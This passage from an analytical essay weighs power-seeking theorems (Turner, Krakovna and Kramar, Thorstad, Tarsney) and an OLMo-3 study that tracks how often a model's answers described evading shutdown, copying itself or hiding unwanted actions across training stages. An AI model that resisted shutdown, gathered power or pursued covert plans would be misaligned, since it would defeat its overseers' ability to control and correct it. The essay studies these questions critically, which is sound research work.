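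The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the training rewards. Krakovna and Kramar use CoinRun as a case where the new states do not overlap with the training states. If training left the rewards on new states to chance, agents should have varied widely when the coin was moved, with some going for the coin, others standing still and others jumping into the nearest corner. Instead, they mostly kept running to the end of the level.

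Training seems to have favoured simply continuing what had worked before. An agent like this might run into an off switch on its right and ignore one on its left. We could predict both results from the agent's habit, but not by counting goals.

### Do the counts describe a real agent?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would disempower humanity. For example, an agent can seek POWER in the technical sense because it wants to be well placed to save the whales.

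His Dreamland example challenges the counting itself by replacing Off with a large group of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the agent could settle in any of eight Dreamland states, or else in Left or Right, then 80 per cent of arrangements favour entering Dreamland. Designers could apparently make agents safe by adding enough harmless states. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

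One possible reply is to count only differences that could affect the reward. Turner and Tadepalli attach rewards to four kinds of item in part of their Montezuma's Revenge argument, so a thousand screens in which the agent holds the same items would add nothing to the count. This handles the Dreamland case, but it requires knowing what the agent's reward or goal depends on. The theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to need little such information.

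Thorstad also argues that rearranged values don't influence an agent that doesn't hold them. He gives the example that he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can describe a version of him with those two values swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. The number of other crimes he could have committed makes no difference either. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by counting only goals that fit the training, but they still have to assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those.

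Tarsney gives a more general defence of the thesis, responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to similar doubts from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. His agents have preferences over final outcomes and need not collect a reward at every step. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every gamble over outcomes that the other offers, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated preferences is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could normally get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

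He concedes that this result is fairly elementary, but it still has some content, because an agent may also give something up or take a risk to reach the more powerful position. The larger limitation is that most real choices give up one ability to gain another. He proves that power can't rank all such choices, using a game with three outcomes. In one position, a player can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other two equally likely. In the other, the player can raise the chance of any one outcome to 60 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent for each of the others. The table shows the best expected value for two players.

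| Value of a win, a draw and a loss | Ruling out one result | Raising one result to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first player should rule out a loss, and the second should make a win more likely. No ranking by power alone could predict both choices because, as with stalling, they depend on how much a draw is worth.

Tarsney expects the thesis to be more predictive for agents that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome, than for agents with strong competitors. Self-play tends to give an agent strong competitors, because its opponents improve along with it. The preparation phase in hide-and-seek is a partial exception, since only the hiders could act during it.

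His definition also allows one agent to gain power without taking it from another. In his example, each member of a group of friends could choose the pizza toppings, because the others would go along with any suggestion. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to compete for power, but this also depends on the rules of the game. In Gathering, for example, agents with plenty of apples had no reason to shoot each other.

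Tarsney does not argue that real agents have random goals, so Thorstad's objection to that assumption still applies. The theorems are most useful for suggesting which options might be valuable to an agent whose goal is unknown. Observing the agent's behaviour in training should usually lead to better predictions.

### A language model tested at 16 stages of training

In the OLMo-3 study, Alparslan and colleagues used versions of one language model that its developers had released from several stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Its outcome training, on tasks such as mathematics and coding problems, began after those two stages.

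The researchers gave each of 16 copies the same 76 prompts. The table shows how many answers they counted as instrumental at some of these stages.

| Stage | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Outcome training, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Outcome training, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Outcome training, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
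| Outcome training, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Outcome training can't explain most of the rise, because ten of the 16 extra answers at the peak had appeared before it began. The peak may be partly due to chance, because the counts at the neighbouring steps were much lower. Scoring was also least reliable at the peak, where a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers.

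The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between the first copy and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three began producing them. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

The study measured what the model wrote about imagined situations. The prompts covered six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted actions. In one prompt, the model was helping to organise a climate conference that influential sceptics planned to attend. The prompt asked for its plan, including any steps people might not immediately notice. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers that scored 0.5 or more as instrumental.

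A hider that locks a ramp changes what the seekers can do and may raise its own return. The language model gained nothing by describing a secret plan and may have been following the prompt's hint. Power was also of little use in its training tasks, whereas the hiders learned in the same game in which researchers observed them. The power-seeking theorems therefore do not clearly predict whether these answers should have become more or less common.

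The fall may mean that later copies were less likely to make such plans, or only less likely to write them down. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if later copies reasoned at greater length, more of their answers could have ended before reaching a plan. Counting the unfinished answers would help to check this.

A test closer to the game cases would let the model act. Researchers could give each copy problems with checkable answers and let it request extra computing time, which would help with some problems but not others. They could record how much time each copy requested beyond what it could use, and whether this surplus grew as outcome training continued.
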